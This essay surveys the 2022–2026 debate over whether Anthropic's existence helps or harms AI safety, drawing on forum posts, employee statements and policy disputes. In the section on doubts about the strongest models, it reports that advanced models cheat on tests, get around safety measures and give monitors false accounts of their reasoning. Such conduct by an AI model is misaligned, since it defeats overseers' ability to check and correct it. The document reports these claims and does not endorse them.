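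Greenblatt has also criticised the company. When Amodei published the essay *The Adolescence of Technology* in 2026, Greenblatt objected that it strongly implied Anthropic had the technical problem under control. "I do not think Anthropic has this covered," he wrote, and he expected many of its safety staff to agree. He presumably thinks a lab can be helpful and still fall far short of what is needed.

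These verdicts look to the future and don't settle whether founding Anthropic was a good idea.

The blogger awestover once criticised Anthropic heavily and later called this a mistake. The blogger would prefer capabilities researchers to move to safety or leave AI, but thinks those who won't should work at Anthropic or, failing that, DeepMind. In awestover's view, both have safety teams and a better safety culture than OpenAI, which awestover believed had no safety team at the time.

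An OpenAI employee gave a different kind of reason to be "happy Anthropic exists". They want OpenAI to succeed but not to become a monopoly, and they worry about control of AI ending up in one place. They acknowledged that competition can tempt companies to cut corners, but thought it also produces varied approaches to safety and some joint work between companies. They also praised Anthropic's safety research. The argument for a second lab would hold even if Anthropic were no more careful than OpenAI, but it weakens with each additional strong competitor, since Google would have prevented a monopoly in any case.

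A self-described "Anthropic-blamer" suspected that the employee thought catastrophe was much less likely than the critics did. This critic argued that a balance of harms and benefits that is sensible in a fairly safe world becomes unacceptable in a very dangerous one.

### People who haven't made up their minds

In August 2026 a LessWrong user called Vals Tutor challenged critics to say what they were comparing Anthropic with. Vals Tutor thought "nothing" was an unrealistic answer, because without Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would still be at the frontier, and OpenAI might be pulling ahead in using AI to improve AI. In Vals Tutor's view, critics therefore couldn't show that Anthropic had done net harm just by showing that it had accelerated capabilities. They also had to ask how much it had accelerated alignment research and sensible policy.

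Vals Tutor raised possible benefits by asking whether, without Anthropic, the labs would work as closely with the UK's AI Security Institute, whether there would be as much research on "model organisms" (models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study them), and whether safety work could expect hundreds of billions of dollars in funding. Some people were upset that Anthropic had not kept to its original Responsible Scaling Policy, but in practice it still seemed to do better than OpenAI.

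The funding may be the largest of these benefits, but most of it has not arrived. Presumably it would come from people who give away their Anthropic shares. $200 billion is more than a tenth of the company's value after its first day of trading. Whether so much money would do much good depends on how long researchers have to spend it, and the critics say Anthropic has shortened that time.

Vals Tutor's own answer was "Uncertain", because better worlds were easy to imagine but many had never been real options, and an outsider could hardly tell whether Anthropic had made the wrong trade-offs. Raemon, who asked the same Anthropic employee to have at least three good career plans, was also still "fairly confused about Anthropic despite having thought about it a lot".

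Mowshowitz's verdict depends on how hard the technical problems are. A commenter under *When AI Builds Itself (Anthropic Institute linkpost)* argued similarly that a lab should stop racing if it thinks catastrophe is practically certain, and should race if it sees no danger. Between those extremes, the commenter argued, Anthropic's leaders can justify continuing if they believe that they have better alignment techniques than their competitors and care more about using them.

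Some arithmetic shows why the middle is where a careful lab has the most to offer. Say that careful development halves the odds of catastrophe:

| Chance of catastrophe with a careless lab | With a careful lab | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 1 point |
| 50% | 33% | 17 points |
| 98% | 96% | 2 points |

Adding the same amount of risk to every possible world doesn't change Anthropic's net impact, as the example in the first section showed. But people who expect almost certain doom usually also think that a lab's carefulness makes little difference, and the last row shows one possible reason. The "Anthropic-blamer" may well have been right that the quarrel with the OpenAI employee was ultimately about the level of risk.

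### Would somebody else have taken Anthropic's place?

One person who replied to Samin gave the supporters' main argument. If Anthropic had never existed, investors would still have funded AI research and researchers would still have done it for money, so Anthropic was "just the middleman". The money would have gone through OpenAI, DeepMind, Meta and others instead, and they would have lobbied against regulation far more aggressively. No lab can stop the investment, because investors and customers would go elsewhere, but a lab can direct some of the money to alignment.

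The founders could probably have raised the money from others. Tallinn, who knew them and was there, had no doubt of it. But that shows only that somebody else would have funded these founders, not that another team could have done what they did.

Money alone has not guaranteed success. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, only five companies have been able to spend the billions of dollars that a leading model now costs, and three of them have had little success. Meta has never produced a general-purpose model at the frontier. LessWrong users have argued over whether xAI still counts as a frontier lab, since all 11 of Musk's co-founders have left. The race Alexander imagined between OpenAI, Meta and xAI would therefore have included two struggling companies, and might have been much slower than he supposed.

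A few people can also matter a great deal. A commenter in Samin's thread pointed out that small teams made many of the breakthroughs, often while working on ideas that were unpopular at the time. The commenter gave the example of Alec Radford, who developed the first GPT models at OpenAI, and did not believe that somebody else would have had the same idea a month later.

If talent is scarce, however, Anthropic's effect on the race depends on where its founders would otherwise have gone. If they had left AI altogether, the race would have lost some of its best people, whereas if they had stayed at OpenAI, the race would have had one fewer competitor but much the same talent. Their departure may even have slowed OpenAI for a while.

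In a discussion about how to slow the race, one LessWrong user compared the labs to runners. If you ban two of the three fastest runners, the winner will on average take longer. Unlike runners, though, researchers can join another team, and a simple model shows how much that matters. Suppose three equally good labs would take six years on average before one of them builds superintelligence, and that each has the same chance of success in any year, however long it has been trying. Now remove one lab and let a share *r* of its effort move to the other two. The average wait becomes

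18 / (2 + *r*) years.

Suppose also that Anthropic's carefulness lowers the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points, and that each extra year of waiting would lower it by 1 point.

| Share of Anthropic's effort that rivals take over | Average wait without Anthropic | Time lost because of Anthropic | Anthropic's net effect on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 years | 3 years | 1 point worse |
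| Half | 7.2 years | 1.2 years | 0.8 points better |
| All | 6 years | None | 2 points better |

On these invented figures, Anthropic breaks even if rivals would have replaced a quarter of its effort. If each extra year is worth 2 points, it breaks even only at about 57%. If extra years are worth nothing, as Alexander believes, it comes out ahead at any value of *r*.

The claim that others would have filled Anthropic's place matters most to people who think extra time is valuable. Alexander granted the critics' couple of extra years, and his case rests on those years being useless and the remaining labs being careless. The commenter who called Anthropic a middleman needs the claim much more, because that commenter allowed that delay might be all that matters. One LessWrong user, asked whether the world would be better without Anthropic, thought the company probably improves things in the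 short term but makes the short term shorter, "which is way worse". Someone who values time that highly will want very good evidence that Anthropic has not reduced it.

The table also assumes that none of Anthropic's safety work would have happened elsewhere, but some of it surely would have. Daniela Amodei ran safety and policy at OpenAI before she left, and Anthropic's safety researchers could have worked at DeepMind, at nonprofits or in government. If half the benefit would have happened anyway, the carefulness adds 1 point instead of 2. The lost time still subtracts 1.2 points, so the middle row changes from 0.8 points better to 0.2 points worse. Supporters who argue that rivals would have done Anthropic's capabilities work anyway have to explain why nobody would have done its safety work.

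One explanation is that safety work inside a lab depends on who else works there. A commenter under Remmelt's essay argued that when people who worry about AI avoid capabilities jobs, the main effect is that the remaining capabilities researchers care less about the danger, and that any slowdown is a smaller and less important effect. On this view, researchers who care are hard to replace because they make decisions that outsiders cannot. The argument would apply equally well to staying at OpenAI, so it supports taking part in frontier development more than starting another company.

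In another exchange in the thread, a commenter raised the hypothetical case of someone at Anthropic who puts the chance of doom at 15% if Anthropic builds AGI and 30% if another company does. Someone objected that the gap counts in full only if Anthropic builds AGI first and the other companies then don't build their own. The commenter agreed that the net impact was not simply the difference between the two figures, but thought that whichever company comes first might shape the rules and expectations for everyone else.

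If Anthropic has a 40% chance of being first, the figure invented in the previous section, the 15-point gap lowers the overall risk by 6 points. If later systems from its rivals bring back half of the danger it avoided, 3 points are left, and Anthropic's net impact is positive only if its effect on the race adds less risk than that. Three points is still a sizeable benefit, but it comes almost entirely from the assumption that Anthropic's AGI would be half as dangerous as anyone else's. The example was hypothetical and came with no evidence for either of its percentages.

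Bensinger objects to the whole line of reasoning on historical grounds. When people at MIRI privately expressed doubts about OpenAI in its early days, he says, others told them that supporting Sam Altman and Elon Musk was crucial because Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could not be trusted. A few years later, some of the same community supported Anthropic as an improvement on OpenAI. Each new lab may have been a little better than the last, but the earlier ones remained. Bensinger concluded that the people around Open Philanthropy were not good at telling a marginal improvement from something "good enough to actually succeed". The argument that "someone less careful will do it otherwise" has persuaded people to start a lab at least twice, and both times the result was another competitor, though this does not prove that Anthropic made things worse.

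The argument that other labs would replace Anthropic looks different if the company closes now. One supporter complained that people who expect doom spend much of their effort sabotaging one of humanity's best bets, without explaining how a slower Anthropic would lead to a global stop. Someone in Samin's thread offered an explanation, arguing that no company has recently shut down a business worth billions because it might cause human extinction, and that if Anthropic did, the news would frighten the public and other labs' staff into taking the danger much more seriously. Another participant did not think the other labs would change course.

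An announcement that Anthropic was closing would have the most influence if people saw the company as a success that had given up a fortune, which is truer now than in 2021. So a person could consistently believe that little would have changed if Anthropic had never existed, because others would have filled the gap, and that closing it today would change a lot.

Very few people on either side have written down a full estimate. One commenter told Samin's readers that they "broadly" considered Anthropic a net positive and had friends on both sides. The commenter asked whether anyone had a good quantitative model that supported the company, and had the impression that hardly any existed. They thought that if either side had to prove its case, it should be Anthropic, which has far more resources and is doing the work that might turn out to be harmful.

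## What current and former employees say

People who have worked at Anthropic can see things that outsiders can only guess at, such as how managers react when someone raises a safety concern. They also have more at stake, since criticizing the company partly means criticizing their own work. Very few have said publicly whether they think its net impact is positive. More often they have said how dangerous they think AI is, whether they trust the company's leaders, or what would make them quit.

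### Carlsmith's reasons and doubts

Carlsmith gives the fullest verdict in his November 2025 essay *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, where he called the company net positive in expectation. He wrote it shortly before he started work there, so he was still judging from outside. He showed it to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing, but said he was speaking only for himself.

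Carlsmith took the job because he thought it might be the best way for him to help the arrival of advanced AI go well. He would help write Claude's constitution and see firsthand what he had been writing about from a distance for years. (Holden Karnofsky, whose essay series *The Most Important Century* drew on the research of Carlsmith's team at Open Philanthropy, had already joined Anthropic.) Carlsmith himself raised the objection that most of the danger from misaligned AI may come from systems that disobey their instructions, in which case better instructions won't help much. He had some sympathy with this, but thought a system that faithfully follows bad instructions could also be dangerous, as King Midas found when he got exactly what he had asked for.

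His case for the company depended on good things that a frontier lab can do and that Anthropic is unusually likely to do. But he distrusted accounts of Anthropic's impact in which it does these things at great cost to its business, and some of the most valuable ones, such as calling for a pause at the right moment, could be very expensive. He thought Anthropic might at some point have to drop out of the race on its own and turn to advocacy or to alignment research that it gives away, and he wished he were more confident that it would.

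He had reached his verdict by imagining the world without Anthropic, but he also saw a problem with this method, since it requires picturing what all the company's staff would be doing instead. He counted the concentration of safety researchers at Anthropic as one argument that the company's impact is net negative, which is close to Habryka's complaint.

Carlsmith thinks there is a double-digit percentage chance that this technology destroys humanity's future, and a serious chance that Anthropic itself causes the disaster or plays an important part in it. He does not believe that anyone has an adequate plan for building superintelligence. The most promising plan he knows of is to be lucky or to have AI systems solve the problem. He thinks the benefits of superintelligence do not currently justify the risk, and that the only respectable reason for a company to try to build it is that someone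 else may do so anyway. He thinks a wiser and better coordinated world would forbid Anthropic and all its competitors from trying.

He stopped short of saying that Anthropic should shut down alone, because some of its competitors seem determined to continue regardless of what others do. His approval therefore depends on the same premise as the "calculated bet" in the constitution he later helped write.

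Carlsmith was fairly lenient about the charge that Anthropic broke a promise not to advance the frontier. He accepted that early investors seem to have got the impression that it wouldn't, and that the company's reputation probably benefited. But he believed Anthropic had made sacrifices to hold back in its early years, which suggested that its reluctance was real until something outweighed it. He had also heard that the company suffered from groupthink and was overconfident about how far it would put safety before profit, and he planned to make up his own mind after he joined.

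One EA Forum reader called the essay "a full justification for not working at Anthropic" and accused Carlsmith of straining to justify taking the job. At one point this comment had 16 disagree votes and 3 agree. The essay had 6 disagree votes and 3 agree, so readers who rejected the accusation did not necessarily approve of his decision. Nine votes are too few to show what the forum thought of it.

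### Employees who have stayed

In a reply to Remmelt's essay about the founders, an employee said they had joined Anthropic in 2021 because they thought it was "an extraordinarily good way" to help AI go well for humanity, and that they still thought so. They considered many of the essay's factual claims wrong and said they would have quit and spoken out years ago if they had agreed with it. They didn't go into detail, but they wanted readers to know that someone with access to a lot of private information strongly disagreed.

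The same employee keeps a written list of things that would make them leave, some drawn up before they joined. They will not count their pay or their promised donations as a reason to stay. They gave two examples from the list:

- a severe or wilful violation of the Responsible Scaling Policy, or misleading the public about it
- the abolition, without a good replacement, of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with the power to appoint a majority of Anthropic's board

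How much an outsider should learn from this person's decision to stay depends on how reliably the list would detect a harmful company. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the employee had an 80% chance of having left by now if Anthropic were doing net harm, and a 10% chance if it were doing good. Staying is then 90 ÷ 20 = 4.5 times as likely if the company is good, which is substantial evidence. If the chance of leaving in the harmful case were only 20%, the ratio would fall to 90 ÷ 80, or about 1.1, and staying would be almost no evidence that the company is good.

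The people who questioned the employee in effect argued for the lower figure. One said that Anthropic's leaders had already let the public and their own staff believe something convenient and untrue about the policy, but did not consider this a severe violation. The same person also thought the trust had formal power over the board but little influence in practice. The employee replied that all five board seats were now full and that it was fine to take a few months to find the right person. Another questioner asked whether the third version of the policy counted as a violation, arguing that if Anthropic can rewrite the policy whenever it becomes too burdensome, it is hard to see what would ever violate it.

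Neither example on the list has much to do with the race. Anthropic could keep its policy and its trust and still bring dangerous AI forward by years. The employee would also leave if they stopped believing that Anthropic was a good way to help, but a general judgement like that is much easier to put off than a response to a specific event.

A commenter on Samin's critique, who had spent hours discussing it with him, suggested that employees keep two possibilities in mind. Anthropic's leaders might have good reasons for actions that look bad from outside, or they might no longer be reliably pursuing the company's mission and be using private information and persuasion to hide this from their staff. An employee called a coordinated deception "extremely implausible", partly because so many people at the company had left OpenAI in protest at similar behaviour.

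The employee thought it much more likely that the leaders mean well and some of what Anthropic does is harmful anyway. Leaders may hold biased beliefs about what would help, or describe events in self-serving ways without feeling that they are deceiving anyone. Staff who care less about the mission may get too little supervision, and some things go wrong in a big organisation. The employee was sure that all of this happens to some extent. They asked, without answering, whether it happens enough to make their own contribution to Anthropic "net negative for the world".

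Samin had rejected the commenter's summary of his views, but he agreed that the employee's list was closer to them. He and the employee therefore roughly agreed on what might be going wrong inside the company, but disagreed about how bad it was.

### Nanda and the limits of inside knowledge

Neel Nanda, a former Anthropic employee now at Google DeepMind, said in 2024 that it was "totally plausible" that Anthropic's impact was net negative, but that he thought the same of almost any significant actor in a complex situation. Critics could easily quote only the first half, but the full comment is very little evidence about Anthropic in particular, since it would apply equally to DeepMind or a large safety charity.

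When someone asked about Anthropic's policy work, Nanda said he had heard only gossip about it, both while he worked there and since. He was somewhat sad that Jack Clark and Dario Amodei had said it was too early to regulate, and also surprised, because he thought they expected powerful AI fairly soon. He would still bet on Anthropic to push harder than any other lab for policies he supports.

Two people were troubled by how little he knew. One had understood that Anthropic's technical staff would notice if the company behaved badly, and would quit or blow the whistle. They cannot do that if they regard policy as someone else's speciality and trust Amodei and Clark to handle it. The other said that a surprising number of people at leading AI policy organisations had told them Anthropic's lobbying was mostly unhelpful, but that employees kept trusting their own policy team instead.

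Anthropic's staff know far more than outsiders about its research, culture and unreleased models. But three of the critics' four main arguments concern the company's effects on competitors, the safety field and legislators, and a researcher at Anthropic may be no better able to judge those than a careful reader of the news. Employees can therefore be right that their colleagues are sincere and their research is good, but still be wrong about the company's net impact.

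One of the two also disliked the question because Anthropic could answer it by showing only that it isn't net negative. This person thought a responsible lab should be much better than barely net positive.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026 more than a thousand employees of AI companies published a joint statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The signers asked the US government to back international work on technical and political ways to control the speed of automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

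A copy of the list saved that day in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employees account for 533 (47%), followed by OpenAI with 330, Google with 191 and Meta with 62. The total had reached 1,324 by early August, according to Willison (2026).

Anthropic is also a smaller company than OpenAI, so its share of staff who signed is higher still. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes figures that Andrew Trask worked out on the first evening, using staff numbers from LinkedIn:

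| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signatures | Staff (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |

Anthropic's staff were about three times as likely to sign as OpenAI's. Both companies endorsed the statement, so an employer's approval can't by itself explain the gap. Campaigning inside Anthropic may have been more thorough, and Amodei's signature probably helped. A simpler explanation is that Anthropic employs more people who worry about losing control of AI. Supporters can welcome that because they want such people at the frontier, while Habryka can cite the same numbers as a sign of how much of the field one company has absorbed. Nine in ten staff had not signed by the first evening, and their views are unknown. Many of them work in sales, recruitment and other jobs far from research.

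Signing does not reveal anyone's opinion of Anthropic's net impact. Amodei signed, along with his co-founders Clark, Jared Kaplan, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann. Other signatories included Carlsmith, who thinks the company is net positive, with reservations, and Nanda, who was listed under Google. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, also signed, six weeks before he resigned and accused the company of gambling with people's lives. People who think Anthropic is a careful company stuck in a race it didn't start and people who think it made the race worse both have strong reason to want the tools.

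The Anthropic signers who left comments agreed on little beyond the request. Jeremy Hadfield did not think the current pace was dangerous yet but wanted the option of slowing down. Luke Bennett thought there was "nothing to lose from collectively slowing down". Grace Atwood wanted companies to move effort towards safety research, which she said did not mean less research and development. Francesca Surraco called for binding regulation immediately because she thought the risks were too serious to leave to voluntary commitments. Swante Scholz, a signer who works at Google, did address his own employer's effect on the world, writing that he worried his company was contributing to a race that makes catastrophe much more likely.

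Nate Soares thought the statement understated the danger. He suspected that many signers used "emerging risks" to mean the end of humanity, while readers would think of hacking incidents like those already in the news. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was ambiguous but approved of it, because a blunter text would have attracted fewer and less important signatures. The organisers got so many signatures by asking for something that people with very different views could accept, which matters when counting the signatures as votes.

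### Coxon's resignation and his colleagues' replies

Coxon, who was 27, worked on capabilities, specifically pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he had resigned. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly, and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The post had 169 million views within five days, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). Another Anthropic researcher, Mrinank Sharma, had resigned publicly that February, and his announcement got about a million views.

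Coxon said that OpenAI's staff had not really taken in what was at stake for civilisation. He said Anthropic's staff understood this well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. This is the usual argument for Anthropic, and he was leaving because people there believed it. He thought the remedy might include a temporary ban on making models more capable, and he urged other researchers to stop telling themselves that "it's happening anyway".

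He also said that executives and senior researchers try to sound sensible in the press but express fear in private. Bensinger, who was outside the company, had accused Anthropic's leaders of much the same thing. Coxon had heard some of the private conversations.

However, Coxon was at Anthropic only briefly. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) quotes the political scientist Ian Bremmer, who was surprised that anyone could be so definite "after six weeks on the job". Press reports put Coxon's start in July, and his name was on the list of Anthropic signers by 28 July, so he must have been there for between six and ten weeks. In that time he could learn how colleagues talk about the danger, but he could hardly have watched the company make many difficult decisions. His view of OpenAI rests on much more experience.

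The resignation was valuable as evidence because people who had been at Anthropic longer responded to it. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10% within the next decade. The rest of his post, given in Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, is about the company itself. Hubinger believed that Anthropic was "trying its best", but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

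In his reply, Hubinger did not say whether Anthropic's net impact is good or bad. The 10% is his estimate of the danger from AI as a whole, whoever builds it, and he did not say whether it would be higher or lower without Anthropic. He credits the company with "trying its best" but admits that it has no plan. A supporter could accept all of this and argue that other labs have no plan either and are trying less hard, while MIRI could accept nearly all of it and conclude that a company without a plan should stop. Hubinger has stayed at Anthropic, which suggests that he thinks his own work there helps. Carlsmith had named him as someone who seemed right to do safety research there, even if the company turned out to be net negative.

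Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, he said companies keep building it because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He also said researchers can nudge AI systems towards better behaviour but have no reliable way to align them.

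Marks's remark about seniority is hard to reconcile with what others have said about Anthropic's leaders. Carlsmith expected to be substantially more worried about misalignment than the typical leader there, and Shlegeris believed that Amodei put the risk of a misalignment catastrophe below 5%. The leaders may have grown more worried during 2026, or Marks may have been including dangers besides misalignment. He was also describing developers in general, so Anthropic's leaders could be an exception.

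Amodei then told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." He had just published an essay calling for the industry to pace itself, though he wrote that this did not mean halting training or technical progress. paddo concluded that the two men agreed about the danger but not about who should be in control. That is a little unfair to Amodei, who had also signed the request for government help with a slowdown. But he and Coxon reached opposite conclusions about whether to keep building in the meantime, a question on which Anthropic's net impact largely depends.

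Newport, a computer scientist, took the employees' posts as proof that Anthropic was recklessly building a weapon, and wrote that they had declared "no interest in stopping". The posts he quotes contain no such declaration, and Hubinger had signed "Pacing the Frontier". Newport doesn't think agents built on language models can become superintelligent by themselves. He believes the danger comes mainly from agents that run for days with hacking tools and no supervision, and that Anthropic and OpenAI could give these up with almost no loss of revenue. So he condemns the company at least as strongly as Coxon does, though he believes the danger is much smaller.

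### Doubts about the strongest models

Five days after Anthropic's share offering, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, 2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be safely released. More than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates told Mills that the models had become difficult, and perhaps impossible, to contain or control in tests.

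The sources gave two main reasons. First, developers train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and a more capable model is better at finding ways to cheat, including by getting around safety measures. Second, researchers have relied on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, but the most advanced models now show less of it and sometimes produce a false account that satisfies the people monitoring them.

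Some insiders thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also discussing whether to keep future models for internal use only. Several said they feared that executives would put profit before safety, or had lost touch with how serious the risks were. This contradicts Marks's finding that the most senior people were the most worried, unless the complaints were mainly about OpenAI. Mills does not separate the two companies' employees, and "many" could mean a few dozen people or most of the research staff.

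An Anthropic spokesperson answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of its models. The spokesperson said the hardest safety work was still to come and that Anthropic might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us". As an example, the spokesperson said the company had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

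If Anthropic holds back a valuable model at great cost, it will have done what Carlsmith was reluctant to count on, and supporters will have much better evidence that a careful company at the frontier makes a difference. Delaying one training run is a smaller sacrifice. Holding models back from customers would also do little to slow the race if Anthropic kept using them to develop new ones.

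## How the verdicts changed from 2022 to 2026

Nobody seems to have polled the same people twice about Anthropic's net impact. LessWrong users voted on it in March 2024, and the 2025 polls had different questions and different respondents. The only way to look for a trend is to compare dated statements, especially from people whose statements about the company changed. Such people are rare. Most of those who responded to a new model, a lobbying campaign or a dropped commitment did so largely in line with their earlier opinions.

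### Goodwill by default

In 2021 much of the safety community treated Anthropic as part of the community. Well-known figures told engineers to apply there, and wealthy allies invested. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation from the EA movement, interviewed co-founder Chris Olah about the company's research agenda in *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*. Some people had doubts, including Wei Dai, who turned down the chance to invest.

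Public objections are easier to find from early 2023, when Anthropic was preparing to launch its first product. In the EA Forum post *Dear Anthropic people, please don't release Claude*, Miller asked what the purpose of a launch was, since it seemed likely only to intensify the arms race. He thought the company should say so if the purpose was to pay for safety research. He disliked the post and deleted most of it, but felt somebody had to raise the issue.

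One reader doubted that the post was needed, suspecting that people at Anthropic were already weighing the issues it raised. Another also disliked the post but wanted a more detailed version, because many newcomers to AI safety had "positive feelings about Anthropic by default" due to its association with EA. Neither reader said that a launch would change their opinion of the company, which released Claude that March. The remark about newcomers is good evidence of goodwill towards Anthropic, since it came from someone who wanted more scrutiny of the company and thought that goodwill was hindering it.

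After the collapse of Bankman-Fried's FTX, another EA Forum user wrote that they had still regarded Anthropic as "something not evil", but that its entry into the AI race had shocked them and left them feeling "conned and used". They wanted the community to demand answers.

Habryka was worried by then but not yet hostile. *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety* (Matuschak, 2023) quotes a statement he made no later than April of that year, in which he described the company's plan as doing a lot of capabilities research to earn a seat at the table, and then being more careful than everyone else. He wrote that the plan "isn't inherently doomed", but that it relied on trusting Anthropic's leaders, and he had little ability to distinguish their moral character from that of FTX's leaders. Without that trust, he thought, the community had merely added a competitor to an arms race. A year later he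 dropped this condition and said that Anthropic had "caused a lot of harm".

80,000 Hours changed much less. In 2023 Remmelt Ellen complained that its job board advertised posts at OpenAI and Anthropic that had little to do with safety, such as prompt engineer and product manager, without warning applicants about either company's record. By early 2024 the organisation had removed one listing and kept the rest. A staff member replied that a job at a lab could be the best step for some readers, "even in non-safety roles". In September 2025 Ellen was still criticising 80,000 Hours for recommending Anthropic to engineers.

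### Claude 3 and the promise about the frontier

On the day Claude 3 came out, a commenter on the EA Forum thread *Anthropic Announces new S.O.T.A. Claude 3* (2024) argued that careful leaders make little difference if they have to make the same decisions as careless ones to stay in charge. The commenter added that even if Anthropic had to remain in the race, it could meanwhile seek agreements with other labs, warn the public that AI might soon automate office work, and call for governments to enforce a worldwide pause. Another commenter thought this described the disagreement as it had stood *before* the release.

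The accusation that Anthropic had broken a promise was newer. Some early investors had understood that Anthropic would not advance the frontier, and people now argued about how many others had thought the same. An employee who joined in 2023, after years of close involvement in the community, had "basically never heard of this" before Claude 3. Someone replied that another staff member had described the belief as widespread in 2022, and privately sent the employee that person's words. The employee said that they contained nothing new and that the public summary of them was inaccurate, but nobody else could check this.

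If much of the community had supported Anthropic because they expected it to stay behind the leaders, the launch of Claude 3 in March 2024 removed a reason for that support, and opinion should have fallen that month. If only a few investors and their friends had heard of the promise, the launch hurt the company's reputation for honesty more than the case for its existence. The LessWrong poll that month included a statement for people who had believed, before Claude 3, that Anthropic had made such a commitment. The vote totals for that statement would be the best evidence in the dispute of how opinion changed, but the surviving text doesn't include them.

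Some people doubted that holding models back would have achieved much. One LessWrong user thought that training the best models without releasing them might have been a good strategy if there had been less excitement about AI. Given the excitement, the user expected information to leak, and thought that competitors mostly need to know that something is possible.

At the end of March, Riggs (2024) wrote in *Was Releasing Claude-3 Net-Negative?* that safety-minded people were discussing the launch a lot and that he wanted a better picture of the considerations. His question was about one release, not Anthropic as a whole. A participant in the argument about the promise also separated the issues, and had no particular opinion on whether Anthropic's release policy was good or bad. Habryka's harsher verdict dates from the same month, but nobody in these exchanges reported changing from approving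 of Anthropic to disapproving of it.

### From SB 1047 to the critics of 2025

Anthropic's lobbying on SB 1047 in 2024 disappointed Neel Nanda and some others who still preferred it to other labs. The angriest reactions came later. In one LessWrong exchange, a critic said that the company had lobbied hard to water down the bill, had tried to kill it, and had behaved better than its rivals only because of internal pressure. Someone found this "basically unforgiveable" even on its own. A defender replied that Anthropic had wanted a weaker bill that could pass instead of a strong one that could not, and that the other two charges were false.

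A sceptic found it hard to believe that firm support from one of the three or so major companies would have made so little difference. They asked whether the defender would endorse the claim that Anthropic's leaders had always done their best to increase regulation that slows capabilities. The sceptic acknowledged that they might be missing some context, but neither of them conceded.

An EA Forum essay from mid-2024 cited Claude 3 and the lobbying to argue that any frontier lab, even one with the best intentions, has to act like a profit-maximising company because it needs billions of dollars from investors who expect a return. The essay advised readers to put less faith in responsible scaling policies and to regard policy jobs at labs as corporate lobbying. It made an exception for technical safety research, because the companies want safe products too.

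In early 2025 a student asked on the same forum why effective altruists were so friendly with Anthropic. Claude 3.7's programming ability had made them doubt whether they would find a software job after college, and had "re-radicalized" them towards AI safety. The student suspected that many people in the field kept quiet because they hoped to work at a lab one day.

One person who replied had moved the opposite way. They had become more optimistic about alignment as they did more technical work, and they did not think Claude 3.7 had raised the risk of extinction. The model had alarmed another reader, and the difference depended largely on how hard each thought alignment was. Matthew Barnett called the work of companies like Anthropic "quite positive", partly because faster medical progress could save people alive now, including members of his family. Another commenter reported that Anthropic's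 talk of using self-improving AI to beat China was turning people against Open Philanthropy.

The most detailed attacks on the company, by Remmelt and Samin, came that autumn. Samin published his in November, the month Carlsmith started working there.

### The weaker pledge, Mythos and the Pentagon

In early 2026, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause unilaterally from its Responsible Scaling Policy, in the policy's third version. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, said the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" that no longer suited its interests. The revision confirmed her existing view that Anthropic had fallen short ever since its first safety policy, by worrying about future catastrophes and neglecting present harms such as fraud, malware and ordinary chatbot errors.

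That April Anthropic delayed the general release of Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities. Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, responded by calling for governments to work together (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos cybersecurity capabilities require urgent international cooperation*). No sceptics seem to be on record as having been won over by the delay, even though Anthropic was holding back a valuable product. The same seems true of the company's clash with the Pentagon over its refusal to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

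Both episodes came up again in October, after someone leaked Anthropic's draft of a federal AI bill that would have overridden a good deal of state law. Anthony Cimino, who runs the company's federal affairs team, said the draft put months-old proposals into legal language and did not include everything Anthropic wanted. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), Mowshowitz answered that a company shows what it is asking for when it circulates a bill, and that Anthropic seemed content with a compromise he would reject.

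Nathan Calvin, who investigates AI companies on behalf of AI safety, responded with nine complaints about Anthropic's past year. They included $500 billion in deals for computing power, the weaker scaling policy, a remark that "you can't do safety from second place", and a letter to Congress that blamed incidents in which Claude had hacked strangers on a misconfiguration. Amodei replied with a list of his own:

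- its work for SB 53, a later California AI law
- strict filters against biological weapons
- the Mythos delay
- the Pentagon dispute
- its refusal to sell to companies based in China
- a gift of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund

He accepted blame for the letter, the remark and the handling of the draft bill. He defended the new scaling policy as necessary for flexibility, and thought the good things that had required sacrifice far outweighed Calvin's list.

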